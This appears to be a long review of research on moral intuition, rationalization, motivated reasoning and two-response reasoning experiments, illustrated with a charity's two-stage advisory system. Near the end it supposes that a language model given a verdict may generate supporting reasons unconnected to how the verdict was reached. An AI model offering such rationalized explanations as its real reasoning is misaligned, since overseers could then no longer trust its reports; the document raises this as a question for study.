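According to Haidt, the wish to get along with other people and the wish to protect one's existing commitments both bias moral reasoning. In one study he cites, people shifted their stated opinions on an issue toward a partner's known views when they were about to discuss it with that partner. He also draws on Ziva Kunda's review of motivated reasoning, which traces the bias mainly to a one-sided search of memory.

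Biased reasoning can still overturn a wrong verdict, but it is less likely to. Haidt lists the conditions under which moral reasoning may be objective: the person has enough time and mental capacity, wants to be accurate, has no earlier verdict to defend, and has nothing at stake socially or ideologically. He thinks laboratory studies with unemotional, hypothetical dilemmas sometimes meet these conditions and so exaggerate the role of reasoning in daily life. The charity's advisory system has no social relationships to protect, but it would still fail one of the conditions because its slow stage begins with a verdict that it could defend.

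Most of the evidence about emotion comes from people who lack it. Psychopaths know the rules of social behavior and understand the harm they do, but don't care about it. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the bridge of the nose, still know moral rules and solve logic problems normally, but they make disastrous decisions in their own lives and have no bodily response to pictures of mutilated or dying people. Among people in general, scores on tests of moral reasoning predict behavior only weakly once researchers take intelligence into account.

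All of this supports the view that people need emotion to act well. We can infer less from it about verdicts, although emotion seems to affect them too. Koenigs and colleagues found that patients with this kind of damage are more likely than other people to make utilitarian judgments when a moral rule conflicts with the best total outcome. One interpretation is that deliberation has more influence on their verdicts because emotion has less. That would fit Haidt's view that reasoning overrides an intuition mainly when the intuition is weak.

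### Explanations made up afterwards

People often misidentify the causes of their own behavior. Nisbett and Schachter gave some participants a placebo pill, said it would cause the same symptoms as electric shock, and then gave them shocks. These participants tolerated four times as much shock as those who had not taken the pill, apparently because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. Only 25% of those who took the pill said they had made this connection. The others invented explanations. One, for example, said he had built radios as a boy and grown used to shocks.

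Haidt thinks people explain their moral verdicts by choosing from a stock of reasons that their culture accepts. Young children often say that an act is wrong because it leads to punishment. But they also say that hitting and pulling hair would be wrong even if no one were punished for it, so they can't be judging these acts by whether they lead to punishment.

Haidt uses the lawyer model to explain why moral arguments are so often bitter and useless. Both sides believe their verdicts rest on their reasons, so each expects to change the other's mind by refuting the other's reasons. He compares this to wagging a dog's tail by hand, hoping to make the dog happy.

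But these findings are about faithfulness and don't show whether a good objection could have changed the verdict. Better evidence for the lawyer model would come from people who keep a verdict even after all their arguments for it have been refuted.

### Moral dumbfounding

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, tried to produce that situation with the story of Julie and Mark. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, describe the procedure before challenging it. An interviewer played devil's advocate with 31 students at the University of Virginia. When a student condemned the act, the interviewer replied that it had harmed no one and that being disgusting did not make it wrong. The share of students who said the act was OK rose from 20% to 32%, a net change of only about four students, and the other 68% still condemned the siblings. Some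 students looked confused, dropped one argument after another, or said that it was "just wrong".

The 68% includes every student who kept the verdict, whether or not they had run out of reasons. Later estimates are mostly lower and vary widely. Haidt and Hersh interviewed liberals and conservatives about several sexual taboos and found dumbfounding in 7% to 60% of participants, depending on the story and the participants' politics.

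McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, point out that the original study had never passed peer review and that nobody had directly replicated it. In the new interviews, participants admitted having no reason in 17% of responses and simply declared the act wrong in 9%. When participants used a computer instead and could select an admission of having no reason, 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample did so. Counting written answers that simply declared the act wrong raised the figures to 32% and 24%. So dumbfounding appears without an interviewer, but in a minority of people, and the size of that minority depends on which responses researchers count.

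### Whether the dumbfounded had reasons

Royzman and colleagues suspected that most people never believed the story was harmless. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its reassurances were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. Ratings averaged 83 for the claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret. They averaged only 25 for the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

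The researchers then interviewed another 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the act. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons students chose from a list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. During the interview, 15 students chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, so they would usually count as dumbfounded.

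Yet all 21 still told the researchers that they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all agreed that withdrawing their reasons had been unjustified. Most explained that they had felt pressure to withdraw them or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm. The interview had changed what students were willing to say much more than it had changed what they believed. Royzman and colleagues add that "it's just wrong" can be shorthand for the principle that incest is wrong whether or not it harms anyone.

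In a final study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who condemned the siblings but had no reasons for it. Of 53 students, 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. Four of the 14 still condemned the siblings, and interviewers pointed out the contradiction. One gave up her verdict, another kept hers but gave up the principle, a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, and the fourth changed nothing. The researchers conclude that one student in 53 was dumbfounded, which is statistically indistinguishable from none.

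That figure is a fair measure of how common dumbfounding is. But the lawyer model also predicts what people do once their reasons are gone, and 39 of the 53 still had a reason, so they can't test that prediction. The woman who changed her principle to save her verdict acted as a lawyer would, unlike the woman who gave up her verdict. Four people are too few to show which response is typical.

In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that people who endorse a reason when a researcher offers it may not have based their verdict on it. They therefore excluded only participants who had also mentioned the reason in their own words. In a further study, participants also had to apply the reason consistently to other situations to be excluded. Few participants met all these conditions for reasons about harm, and evidence of dumbfounding returned. McHugh and colleagues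 also note that four students in 53 was significantly more than zero. The number fell to one only after interviews that put students under social pressure to look consistent.

Their stricter test has the opposite weakness, because it would count someone who vaguely senses a danger but can't put it into words as having no reason. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (2019), Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong cite an earlier critique of Haidt by Saltzstein and Kasachkoff in warning against inferring that people lack reasons just because they can't produce them on the spot.

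The proposed reason is risk. Julie and Mark could not have known beforehand that everything would turn out well, and people condemn a drunk driver even if he gets home safely. In a version of the story about first cousins, participants who thought harm had been more likely also judged the act more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64 (where 1 would be a perfect match). But a correlation can't show which belief came first. Haidt had raised this problem about abortion, suggesting that people may believe life begins at conception because they feel abortion is wrong, rather than the reverse.

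Stanley and colleagues tried to settle the direction of causation with an experiment on 636 people. Some read three ways the cousins' act could have caused harm, such as failed contraception. Others read three irrelevant ways events could have differed, such as the cabin being in the mountains instead of near the beach. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, the cousins' act received an average rating of 5.04 from those who read about the risks and 4.57 from those who read the irrelevant changes. For a woman who cooks and eats flesh from a corpse, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11.

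A consideration about harm can therefore affect verdicts on these taboos, though the effect is small. The participants did not think of the risks themselves, so in Haidt's terms this is closer to persuasion by others than to private reasoning.

The evidence on disgust, which Haidt regards as the source of the verdict, is mixed. In another of Stanley and colleagues' experiments, condemnation of the cousins correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61). Royzman and colleagues found that disgust no longer predicted condemnation once they accounted for doubts about the siblings' future relationship.

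### Strong arguments and time to think

If people privately weigh arguments, a strong argument should persuade them more than a weak one, especially when they have time to see the difference. Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested this in 2012. Participants read about incest between consenting adult siblings, then read either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. Some answered immediately and others had time to reflect. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among participants who had time to reflect.

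This result became an important piece of evidence against the lawyer model, but it has not held up well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications with Czech students, both using much larger samples than the original study. Participants had either no time or two minutes to think. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made any difference, separately or together. Among 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, and having two minutes to think did not increase it. The effect may not exist, or it may depend on the setting or on who takes part.

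The failure to find the effect removes what looked like direct evidence that a short period of private thought helps people tell good moral arguments from bad ones. It doesn't show that reflection never works, because people are especially hard to persuade about incest and two minutes is a short time to reflect.

Haidt proposed a test that interferes with people's reasoning while they judge. If reasoning only follows the verdict, a distracting task should make the reasons worse but not change the initial verdict. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* that mental load can make people less likely to give reasons. This fits the lawyer model but doesn't prove it, since load should also disrupt reasoning that could have corrected the verdict.

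### Correction in private and correction by others

Other research suggests that Haidt was right to allow for some private correction. Stanley and colleagues cite an experiment in which many people changed a moral verdict after being reminded that they agreed with a certain principle. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences. But in 2018, Stanley and a different group of colleagues found that people who evaluated reasons against their decision in a dilemma rarely changed it and ended up more confident. Two-response experiments measure such changes more directly.

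The dumbfounding studies can't show how often people should have changed their minds, because there is no agreed answer about Julie and Mark. A student who still condemns them after a long interview may be stubborn, or may have considered the interviewer's arguments and found them weak. Haidt proposes a more useful sign of after-the-fact reasoning: a verdict that stays the same when the facts change greatly. Dahl and Waltzer's participants did not show this sign, because their verdicts on pushing a man to his death depended on what he had done.

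The best-supported version of Haidt's claim is the modest one, that people often form a moral verdict before they reason about it and that thinking alone is an unreliable way to correct it. Royzman and colleagues' interviews contradict the stronger claim that people typically condemn things for no reason at all.

The social half of the model offers an imperfect remedy. Haidt expects little from lessons in reasoning, which seldom carry over outside the classroom. He advises people to discuss moral questions with partners they respect for their wisdom and open-mindedness, who can trigger intuitions that compete with the first one. But he thinks arguments persuade by changing how a listener feels about a case, not by their logic. He cites Martin Luther King Jr.'s "I Have a Dream" speech, which relied more on metaphor and imagery than on formal argument. A vivid but misleading description could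 presumably change a verdict in the same way, so openness to other people's influence does not ensure that the verdict is scrutinized.

Who the other people are also matters. Friends tend to adopt each other's verdicts without hearing reasons, and opponents with strong intuitions may move further apart as they argue. The charity's director would gain little from a colleague who also felt at once that the donor's money was untouchable. A colleague who had just come back from the flooded streets might prompt a competing intuition, and one who asked whether anybody had telephoned the donor could lead the director to find out what the donor wants instead of relying on either intuition.

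## How a conclusion reached first biases the search for reasons

People who reason like Haidt's lawyer may defend a conclusion because they want it to be true, or they may not care whether it is true and defend it only because it is the answer they already have. Either can produce rationalization, so an adviser with nothing to gain may still rationalize their first answer.

### Wanting a conclusion to be true

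Kunda's review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which Haidt drew on, distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they think most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it.

In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters when they search memory for support. Someone who wants to believe they will do well at college may recall more past successes than failures, then work out a theory of why people with their personality tend to succeed. Each memory may be accurate, but people don't notice that they have recalled only part of what they know, or that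 they could have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted it.

The need for a plausible justification limits what people can believe. They often have to accept a conclusion they dislike when the arguments for it are strong. How well this protects against bias depends on the subject. It is hard to build a good case that a bank balance is higher than it is, but easy to build one for a convenient view of what an absent donor would have wanted.

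Researchers have given people accuracy goals by telling them, for example, that they will have to justify their judgments to others. People given these goals relied less on ethnic stereotypes when they graded essays, and in a simulated murder trial they were less inclined to weigh early evidence more heavily than later evidence. But the instruction had no effect when people received it after seeing the information, even though they had not yet given their judgment. Slow deliberation that starts after the first verdict may therefore start too late to benefit from a wish to be careful.

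Trying to be accurate can also make judgments worse. In one experiment Kunda cites, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone thought harder and so gave more weight to irrelevant details.

### Asking whether one can believe something or must

A wish's influence on a conclusion also depends on how much evidence a person demands. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich proposed that people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they dislike. People can find some support for almost any claim and some flaw in almost any evidence, so each question tends to lead them to the answer they want.

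Suppose the charity's director hopes to spend the library money on housing, and finds an old e-mail in which the donor told the charity to use its judgment. The director would ask whether the e-mail can be read as covering a flood, and it easily can. A director who wanted to refuse would ask whether the e-mail proves that the donor would agree, and it doesn't.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested this idea with a puzzle. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The solver must pick only the cards needed to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people overlook the 7 and choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever letter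 is on its other side. Typically only 10% to 20% solve the puzzle.

In the first study, 44 students at Cornell University filled in a questionnaire that classed their emotions as highly changeable or stable. Some then tested the claim that, in a group of monks and rabbis, everyone with highly changeable emotions had died early. Others tested the same claim about people with stable emotions. To test the claim, they chose from cards showing the two emotional types, an early death and a late death. Of the 24 students who tested a claim about people like themselves, 11 (46%) chose the right cards, compared with two of the other 20 (10%). Students of both emotional types tested both claims, so the wording can't explain the difference.

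In a second study, students tested stereotypes. Among those who tested a negative claim about a group they belonged to, such as women testing the claim that all women are bad drivers, 52% chose the right cards, compared with 14% to 20% in the other conditions. People did no better than usual when they tested a flattering claim about their own group, so familiarity with the stereotype was not enough to improve their choices.

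These samples are small, but the differences are large. They show that wanting a claim to be false can improve reasoning, since students who wanted this looked for the card that could refute it. Dawson and colleagues doubt that these students had learned anything they could use on another puzzle. They also report that people who look hard for flaws in an unwelcome claim usually accept it if the evidence is good. The damage comes from applying this scrutiny unevenly, because a slow stage that tested only unwelcome verdicts would correct errors only among those verdicts.

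### Defending an answer without wanting it

Many results that look like wishful thinking have another explanation. Critics in the 1970s argued that people may draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with almost identical methods, one suggesting that executions deter crime and the other that they do not. Participants rated the study that contradicted their view as much more poorly conducted. They may have wanted it to be wrong or just found its result surprising.

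In *Rationalization in a reasoning task*, Evans and Wason (1976) gave each group of participants a different solution to the same reasoning problem, told them it was correct, and asked them to justify it. Participants had no reason to prefer their solution beforehand, but they tended to find reasons for whichever one they received and were generally very confident that those reasons were right.

The experimenter had told these participants that a justification existed, so they had reason to expect one. But the wrong solutions had no sound justification, and failing to find one should have made the participants doubt what they had been told. They treated poor evidence as good, like the invented reasoner whose search for reasons nearly always succeeds.

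Something similar seems to happen with answers people choose for themselves. People are often overconfident on questions with two possible answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that this happens because people concentrate on evidence for the answer they have chosen. When participants in their study first had to list reasons for and against both answers, their confidence matched their accuracy much better.

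Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice, gives more direct evidence. In the original experiment, described in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, experimenters asked people which of two women's faces was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of 15 trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Some then praised features that only the face in their hand had, while others described the face they had picked.

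In the experiment that reversed people's moral survey answers, Hall and colleagues also had three raters read transcripts of the participants' explanations without knowing which answers had been reversed. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that at least one explanation clearly supported the opposite of the original view. The reversals that participants missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals.

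Hall and colleagues see some support here for Haidt's view that people construct moral arguments after reaching a verdict. But they also point out that if people have strong gut feelings about moral questions, the reversed answers should have felt wrong, and often they apparently did not.

None of these experiments completely removes a person's stake in the answer, since participants may want to look consistent or to be helpful. Hall and colleagues tried to reduce such pressure by telling people there was no time limit and nobody would judge or dispute their opinions. But participants clearly had no reason to want the reversed answer itself, since it contradicted their own.

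### Starting from a number

In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic demonstration of anchoring, a rigged wheel stopped at either 10 or 65. People then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number in front of them, move toward a more plausible one, and stop too soon. Others have suggested that the number brings compatible facts to mind. That would make anchoring a biased search of memory like the one Kunda describes, except that the person has no wish to reach a particular answer.

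Kunda cites experiments in which people anchored less when they expected others to evaluate their judgments, and more when they were under time pressure. Effort therefore seems to reduce anchoring, at least when people know beforehand that they will need it. It may help less with verdicts, because a person who becomes slightly less sure that something is wrong still gives the same verdict, whereas moving an estimate from 65% to 45% can improve it.

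### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber offer an answer to De Neys's puzzle about why people make the effort to justify their intuitions. They suggest that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. People depend on what others tell them but have to be wary of being misled. A speaker whom listeners don't trust can still persuade them by showing that a claim follows from things they already accept. Reasoning helps speakers find such arguments and listeners check them.

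If this is right, people should be biased when they produce arguments, since a speaker gains little by making the other side's case, but more even-handed when they evaluate other people's, since a listener benefits from telling good arguments from bad. Mercier and Sperber likewise interpret motivated reasoning as preparation for defending an opinion that others might challenge.

Some of the evidence comes from the card puzzle, in which people tend to choose the cards the rule mentions, E and 4. If the rule instead says that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number, they choose the same two cards and are now correct. So people appear to choose from a quick sense of what is relevant, and then use reasoning to justify the choice.

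About 10% of people solve the standard puzzle alone, but in groups the figure has reached 80%. Transcripts show that most group members change their minds only after someone has thoroughly convinced them, so they aren't just copying whoever seems cleverest. Offering people money for the right answer doesn't improve results by a similar amount.

This success depends on disagreement. When everyone in a group starts with the same view, they add arguments for it that nobody examines, and the view tends to grow stronger. It also depends on the problem having an answer that anyone who sees it can demonstrate to the others, as in the card puzzle. People can seldom demonstrate a moral verdict in this way.

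The theory's evolutionary part is harder to test. Mercier and Sperber argue that it makes predictions that could fail, such as a difference between how people produce and evaluate arguments. But that difference could also arise because people find it easier to see flaws in arguments for conclusions they already doubt, whatever reasoning evolved to do.

### Judging one's own arguments as someone else's

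To fairly compare how people produce and evaluate arguments, an experimenter needs them to evaluate the same arguments they produced. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) did this with a version of the choice blindness trick. Participants solved five short logic puzzles and explained their answers. They then saw each puzzle again with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their own answer. For one puzzle, the explanation was actually their own, and the researchers told them they had given a different answer.

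In the first experiment, with 237 people, those who did not notice the trick rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

The second experiment, with 174 people, added a quick answer at the start, which participants then had to justify and could change. The average score stayed at 2.9 out of 5 after they justified their answers. On one puzzle, the researchers later presented participants' own arguments as someone else's. The people who didn't notice had earlier changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones when justifying them, so their reasoning was no better than chance at picking out errors. When they thought the arguments were someone else's, they rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

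Trouche and colleagues conclude that people are lazy about their own arguments and careful about other people's. This conclusion is weaker because the main results leave out about half of the participants, who said they had noticed the trick, and because those who had solved the puzzle were more likely to notice. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a *Discover* article about the study, therefore mentions the skeptical interpretation that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention.

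The other problem is that people who rejected an argument usually kept the answer that the researchers had falsely told them was theirs. Of the people with a sound argument, 43% turned it down in favor of a wrong answer they had never given. They seem to have been defending a supposed first answer more than carefully evaluating the argument, so the high overall rejection rates could come partly from the bias that the experiment was meant to reduce. The better evidence of scrutiny is that people rejected bad arguments much more often than good ones, which they had failed to do when they thought the arguments were their own.

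### Whether better reasoners rationalize better

If people use reasoning to defend a conclusion, those who reason well might be better at defending wrong ones. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 1,111 US adults. The researchers measured participants' numeracy, which is both skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. They then gave each participant a table of results from a fictional study of either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

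The tables were designed to mislead. Suppose, for example, that 200 people who used the cream got better and 100 got worse, while 90 people who didn't use it got better and 30 got worse. Only 67% of the cream's users improved, compared with 75% of the others, but the cream looks effective because 200 is the largest number.

As expected, the most numerate participants did substantially better than others on the skin cream problem. When the same numbers were about the handgun ban, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. To explain this, Kahan and colleagues argue that people have an incentive to reach the answer their group favors, because one citizen's mistake about gun policy changes almost nothing, but disagreeing with friends and coworkers about it can harm that person socially. Numerate people, they argue, are more skilled at reaching the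 favored answer.

The result became well known as evidence that intelligence makes bias worse, but it could arise without clever people building better arguments for false conclusions. Most people are drawn to the misleading answer at first. They can stop there if it suits their politics, but otherwise they have a reason to keep checking, and only numerate people are likely to find the correct answer when they do. That alone would make numerate people more divided, and it would match the pattern Dawson and colleagues found with the cards, in which people check the conclusions they dislike.

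Later studies have also cast doubt on the result itself. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, used a similar task and found motivated reasoning in general, but no sign that it was stronger in numerate people. In an e-mail published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their study differed from his in sample size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and politics. He argued that calling it a failed replication was misleading, and the researchers acknowledged the point. But *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a large study with methods fixed in advance, did not reproduce the effect either.

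The claim that better reasoners are more biased is therefore unproven. Other research that Mercier and Sperber cite links bias to knowledge instead of numeracy. In one study of political arguments, the best-informed participants were the most likely to become more extreme after reading the other side, apparently because they could think of more objections. There is better support for the more modest claim that ability gives little protection. Mercier and Sperber report that everyone favors evidence for their own view to some degree, whatever their general intelligence. A charity that replaced its slow stage with a more capable one could not assume that rationalization would decrease.

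### Why a machine needs no motive

Rationalization does not always come from a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Evans and Wason's participants had no evident reason to prefer the solution they received, but they justified it when it was marked as correct and they were asked to explain it. The slow stage of the charity's advisory system is in much the same position when it receives "not permissible, 80% confidence" and instructions to explain the decision. Its designers therefore can't treat its lack of personal motives, such as fear of disappointing friends or dying early, as a safeguard.

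A language model could rationalize in this way just by continuing a text. If the verdict is already on the page, the most likely continuation may be reasons that support it. Much of the human writing that models learn from argues for a conclusion the writer had already reached. Experiments are needed to find out whether models actually behave like this, and researchers have tried tricks like those of Hall and colleagues on language models too.

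People usually look for rationalization by asking who benefits from the conclusion. Asking this would not help the charity's director, because the system gains nothing from either verdict.

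## How often people change a first answer after thinking

Psychologists can study what deliberation does to a first answer without knowing anyone's motives. They can measure how long people take to choose between two competing answers, or ask for an immediate answer and then a second one after unlimited time to think. People often keep their first answer, perhaps because they rationalized it, but perhaps also because it was right or because they never reconsidered it.

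### Two responses to a conflict

Suppose a study tested 995 nurses and 5 doctors. One participant, Paul, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb and invests a lot of time in his career. Is he more likely to be a nurse or a doctor? The description suggests he is a doctor, but the large majority of nurses in the study suggests he is a nurse.

Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015), in *What makes us think?*, use this problem to explain a three-stage model of reasoning:

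1. The fast system produces one or more answers, some sooner than others. "Doctor" usually comes first.
2. The mind monitors these answers for conflict. If it detects none, the person accepts the first answer after a cursory check.
3. If it detects a conflict, the person deliberates. They may rationalize, which means working to justify the first answer without seriously considering the other. Or they may "decouple" from the first answer, which means suppressing it in favor of another intuition or a new answer built from several.

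Pennycook and colleagues illustrate the difference between rationalizing and decoupling with an observer who takes a shy, nerdy person for a computer technician. The observer might rationalize that guess by imagining a conference full of shy, nerdy technicians, or decouple from it by imagining an outgoing technician. A person can also move back and forth between the two.

Pennycook and colleagues, like De Neys with his uncertainty measure, hold that conflict between intuitions starts deliberation, but they put more emphasis on how this can fail. If the competing answer comes to mind much later than the first, the person may never notice the conflict.

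### Timing rationalization and decoupling

To test the model, Pennycook and colleagues shortened the problems to reduce the effect of differences in reading speed. Participants saw two groups, such as nannies and politicians, then a single trait, such as "kind", then the size of each group. The trait and the group sizes pointed to the same answer in half of the 132 problems and conflicted in the rest, where participants had to choose between the group that fit the stereotype and the larger group.

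The 62 students in the first experiment took an average of 696 milliseconds to answer when there was no conflict. When there was one, they took 1,095 milliseconds to give the stereotype answer and 1,258 to give the majority answer, which they chose 44% of the time. Because the researchers assume that the stereotype comes to mind first, they attribute the extra 399 milliseconds before a stereotype answer to noticing the conflict and then rationalizing, and the extra 562 before a majority answer to decoupling.

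Those could be two measurements of the same hesitation, so later experiments were designed to change one without the other. In one, some students saw extreme numbers, such as 995 and 5, and others moderate ones, such as 700 and 300. In another, some students saw the numbers after the trait and others before it. The table gives the extra time compared with problems without a conflict, to the nearest 10 milliseconds.

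| Condition | Before a stereotype answer | Before a majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme numbers | 600 | 720 |
| Moderate numbers | 120 | 690 |
| Numbers after the trait | 620 | 600 |
| Numbers before the trait | 280 | 990 |

Moderate numbers shortened the hesitation before stereotype answers but barely changed the hesitation before answers that abandoned the stereotype. Showing the numbers first shortened the hesitation before one kind of answer and lengthened it before the other. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but most of the separate comparisons weren't. This is good evidence that different things happen when people stay with the stereotype and when they abandon it.

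The slowdown is weaker evidence that people who keep their first answer are rationalizing. Pennycook and colleagues measured only time, and they acknowledge that participants may have been weighing the stereotype against the numbers. Someone who weighed both fairly and chose the stereotype would have been slow too. Half a second is also very little time to construct a justification.

Another difficulty is that the stereotype answer may sometimes have been correct when the numbers were moderate, so people who gave it with little hesitation may have had little reason to hesitate. With 995 politicians and 5 nannies, a kind person is more likely to be a nanny only if kindness is more than 199 times as common among nannies. With 700 and 300, kindness has to be only about 2.3 times as common. In a survey the researchers used to choose the traits, 18 people picked "kind" as typical of nannies and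 one picked it as typical of politicians.

Judging by their response times, some people seem never to have noticed a conflict or started to deliberate. In the first experiment, 10 of 58 students were no slower to give stereotype answers when those answers conflicted with the numbers. On the conflict problems, they chose the majority answer only 6% of the time, about as often as they made mistakes on problems without a conflict.

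In a third experiment, students who described themselves as open-minded and fond of thinking hesitated longer before stereotype answers, but not before majority answers. The correlation for stereotype answers was a weak 0.28 when the numbers were moderate. If Pennycook and colleagues are right about what hesitation before a stereotype answer means, a reflective temperament goes with more rationalization, not simply with better decoupling.

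### Asking for the answer twice

A two-response experiment records a person's first answer, which response times don't reveal. The bat-and-ball problem shows why this matters. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Many people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so

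x + (x + 1) = 1.10

which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents.

An ordinary experiment records only the final answer. Suppose Ana and Ben both correctly answer "5 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem. Ana may have thought of 10 cents, checked it and corrected herself, while Ben thought of 5 cents straight away. Researchers can tell them apart by asking for one answer within a few seconds and another after time to think. They can also distinguish Carla, who says "10 cents" both times, from someone who first says "5 cents" and changes to "10 cents" after thinking.

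On the traditional default-interventionist view, most people who get such problems right should be like Ana. This view rests on an assumption De Neys calls "exclusivity", which is that people can reach one type of answer only through deliberation.

Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this in *Fast logic?* with 419 people in four experiments. They used problems like the one about nannies and politicians, along with syllogisms in which logic conflicts with belief. An example is "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since plenty of things that need water are not flowers.

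In the first experiment, participants were told to give the first answer that came to mind. In the second, they had three seconds to answer, roughly the time another group had needed just to read a problem and click. In the third, they had to remember a pattern of dots while answering, which occupies working memory. The fourth combined the deadline with the memory task. Because the results were similar, the table shows averages across all four experiments for problems in which intuition conflicted with logic or probability.

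| First answer | Final answer | Group-size problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People changed about 13% of their answers on the group-size problems and 10% on the syllogisms, more often for the better than for the worse. But most of the correct final answers had been correct from the start (75% on the group-size problems and 88% on the syllogisms). Bago and De Neys later found evidence that correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem can be intuitive too.

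In the same data, people overturned wrong first answers more often than right ones. They overturned 15% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones on the group-size problems, and 11% and 8% on the syllogisms. Because so many first answers were wrong, this was enough to raise accuracy from 33% to 40% on the group-size problems and from 46% to 48% on the syllogisms. If 80% of first answers had been right, the rates from the group-size problems would have lowered accuracy to about 75%.

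Final answers also followed first answers closely. On the group-size problems, people ended with the right answer 90% of the time if they had started with it and 15% if they hadn't. That gap of 75 grew to 81 percentage points on the syllogisms. Rationalization would produce large gaps like these, but so would differences in ability. The experimenters didn't assign people their first answers, so those who started with the right one were probably better at the problems.

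### Why the answers stayed the same

We learn little when people keep a right answer after deliberating, because they would have kept it whether they scrutinized it or rationalized it. Wrong answers are more informative. When people had as much time as they wanted, they kept 85% of their wrong answers on the group-size problems and 89% on the syllogisms.

Many people who kept their first answers may hardly have deliberated, so their results may be weaker evidence against deliberation than they look. Whether right or wrong, these people were very confident both times and spent less time on the second answer than those who changed. People mostly changed answers they had been less confident about at first. The simplest reading is that many people kept wrong answers because they felt too certain to reconsider them. Some may still have rationalized, since people can find a satisfying justification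 quickly.

Deliberation can also improve a person's explanation of an answer without changing the answer, as De Neys suggested in his commentary on Cushman. If Ben says "5 cents" at once, he may be unable to say why until he has written down the equation. In 2025, Beauvais, Voudouri and colleagues reported that deliberation helps people justify sound intuitions. Sound justifications became more common after people had time to think.

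Ben's explanation is post-hoc but sound, like the mathematician's proof of her hunch. Carla would be rationalizing if an argument she had never checked made her more convinced of 10 cents, much as Evans and Wason's participants justified whatever solution they received. To distinguish rationalization from sound post-hoc explanation, an experimenter has to examine the quality of the justifications for both right and wrong answers, as well as how many answers changed.

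The best test of whether people favor their own first answers would assign those answers at random. Trouche and colleagues came close by presenting people's own arguments as someone else's. People then became better at telling bad arguments from good ones, which suggests a bias toward one's own answer that high confidence and good first answers can't fully explain.

### Whether a deadline isolates intuition

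All of this depends on the first answer being intuitive, which critics can reasonably doubt. Dual-process theories don't specify how many seconds intuition takes, so someone who answers correctly in two seconds may just have deliberated quickly. The problems in earlier two-response studies were so long that pilot tests suggested a 12-second deadline, which leaves plenty of time to deliberate.

Bago and De Neys's best reply to the objection that correct first answers depended on deliberation is the result of their dot-memory task. Memorizing a pattern of dots occupies working memory, so it should have made correct first answers rarer if they required deliberation, but they were at least as common with the task as without it.

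Some right first answers could also have been guesses, since a guess between two options is right half the time. But on problems without a conflict, 93% of first answers about group size were right, so few of them could have been guesses. For syllogisms the figure was only 77%, so some of the right first answers there may have been lucky.

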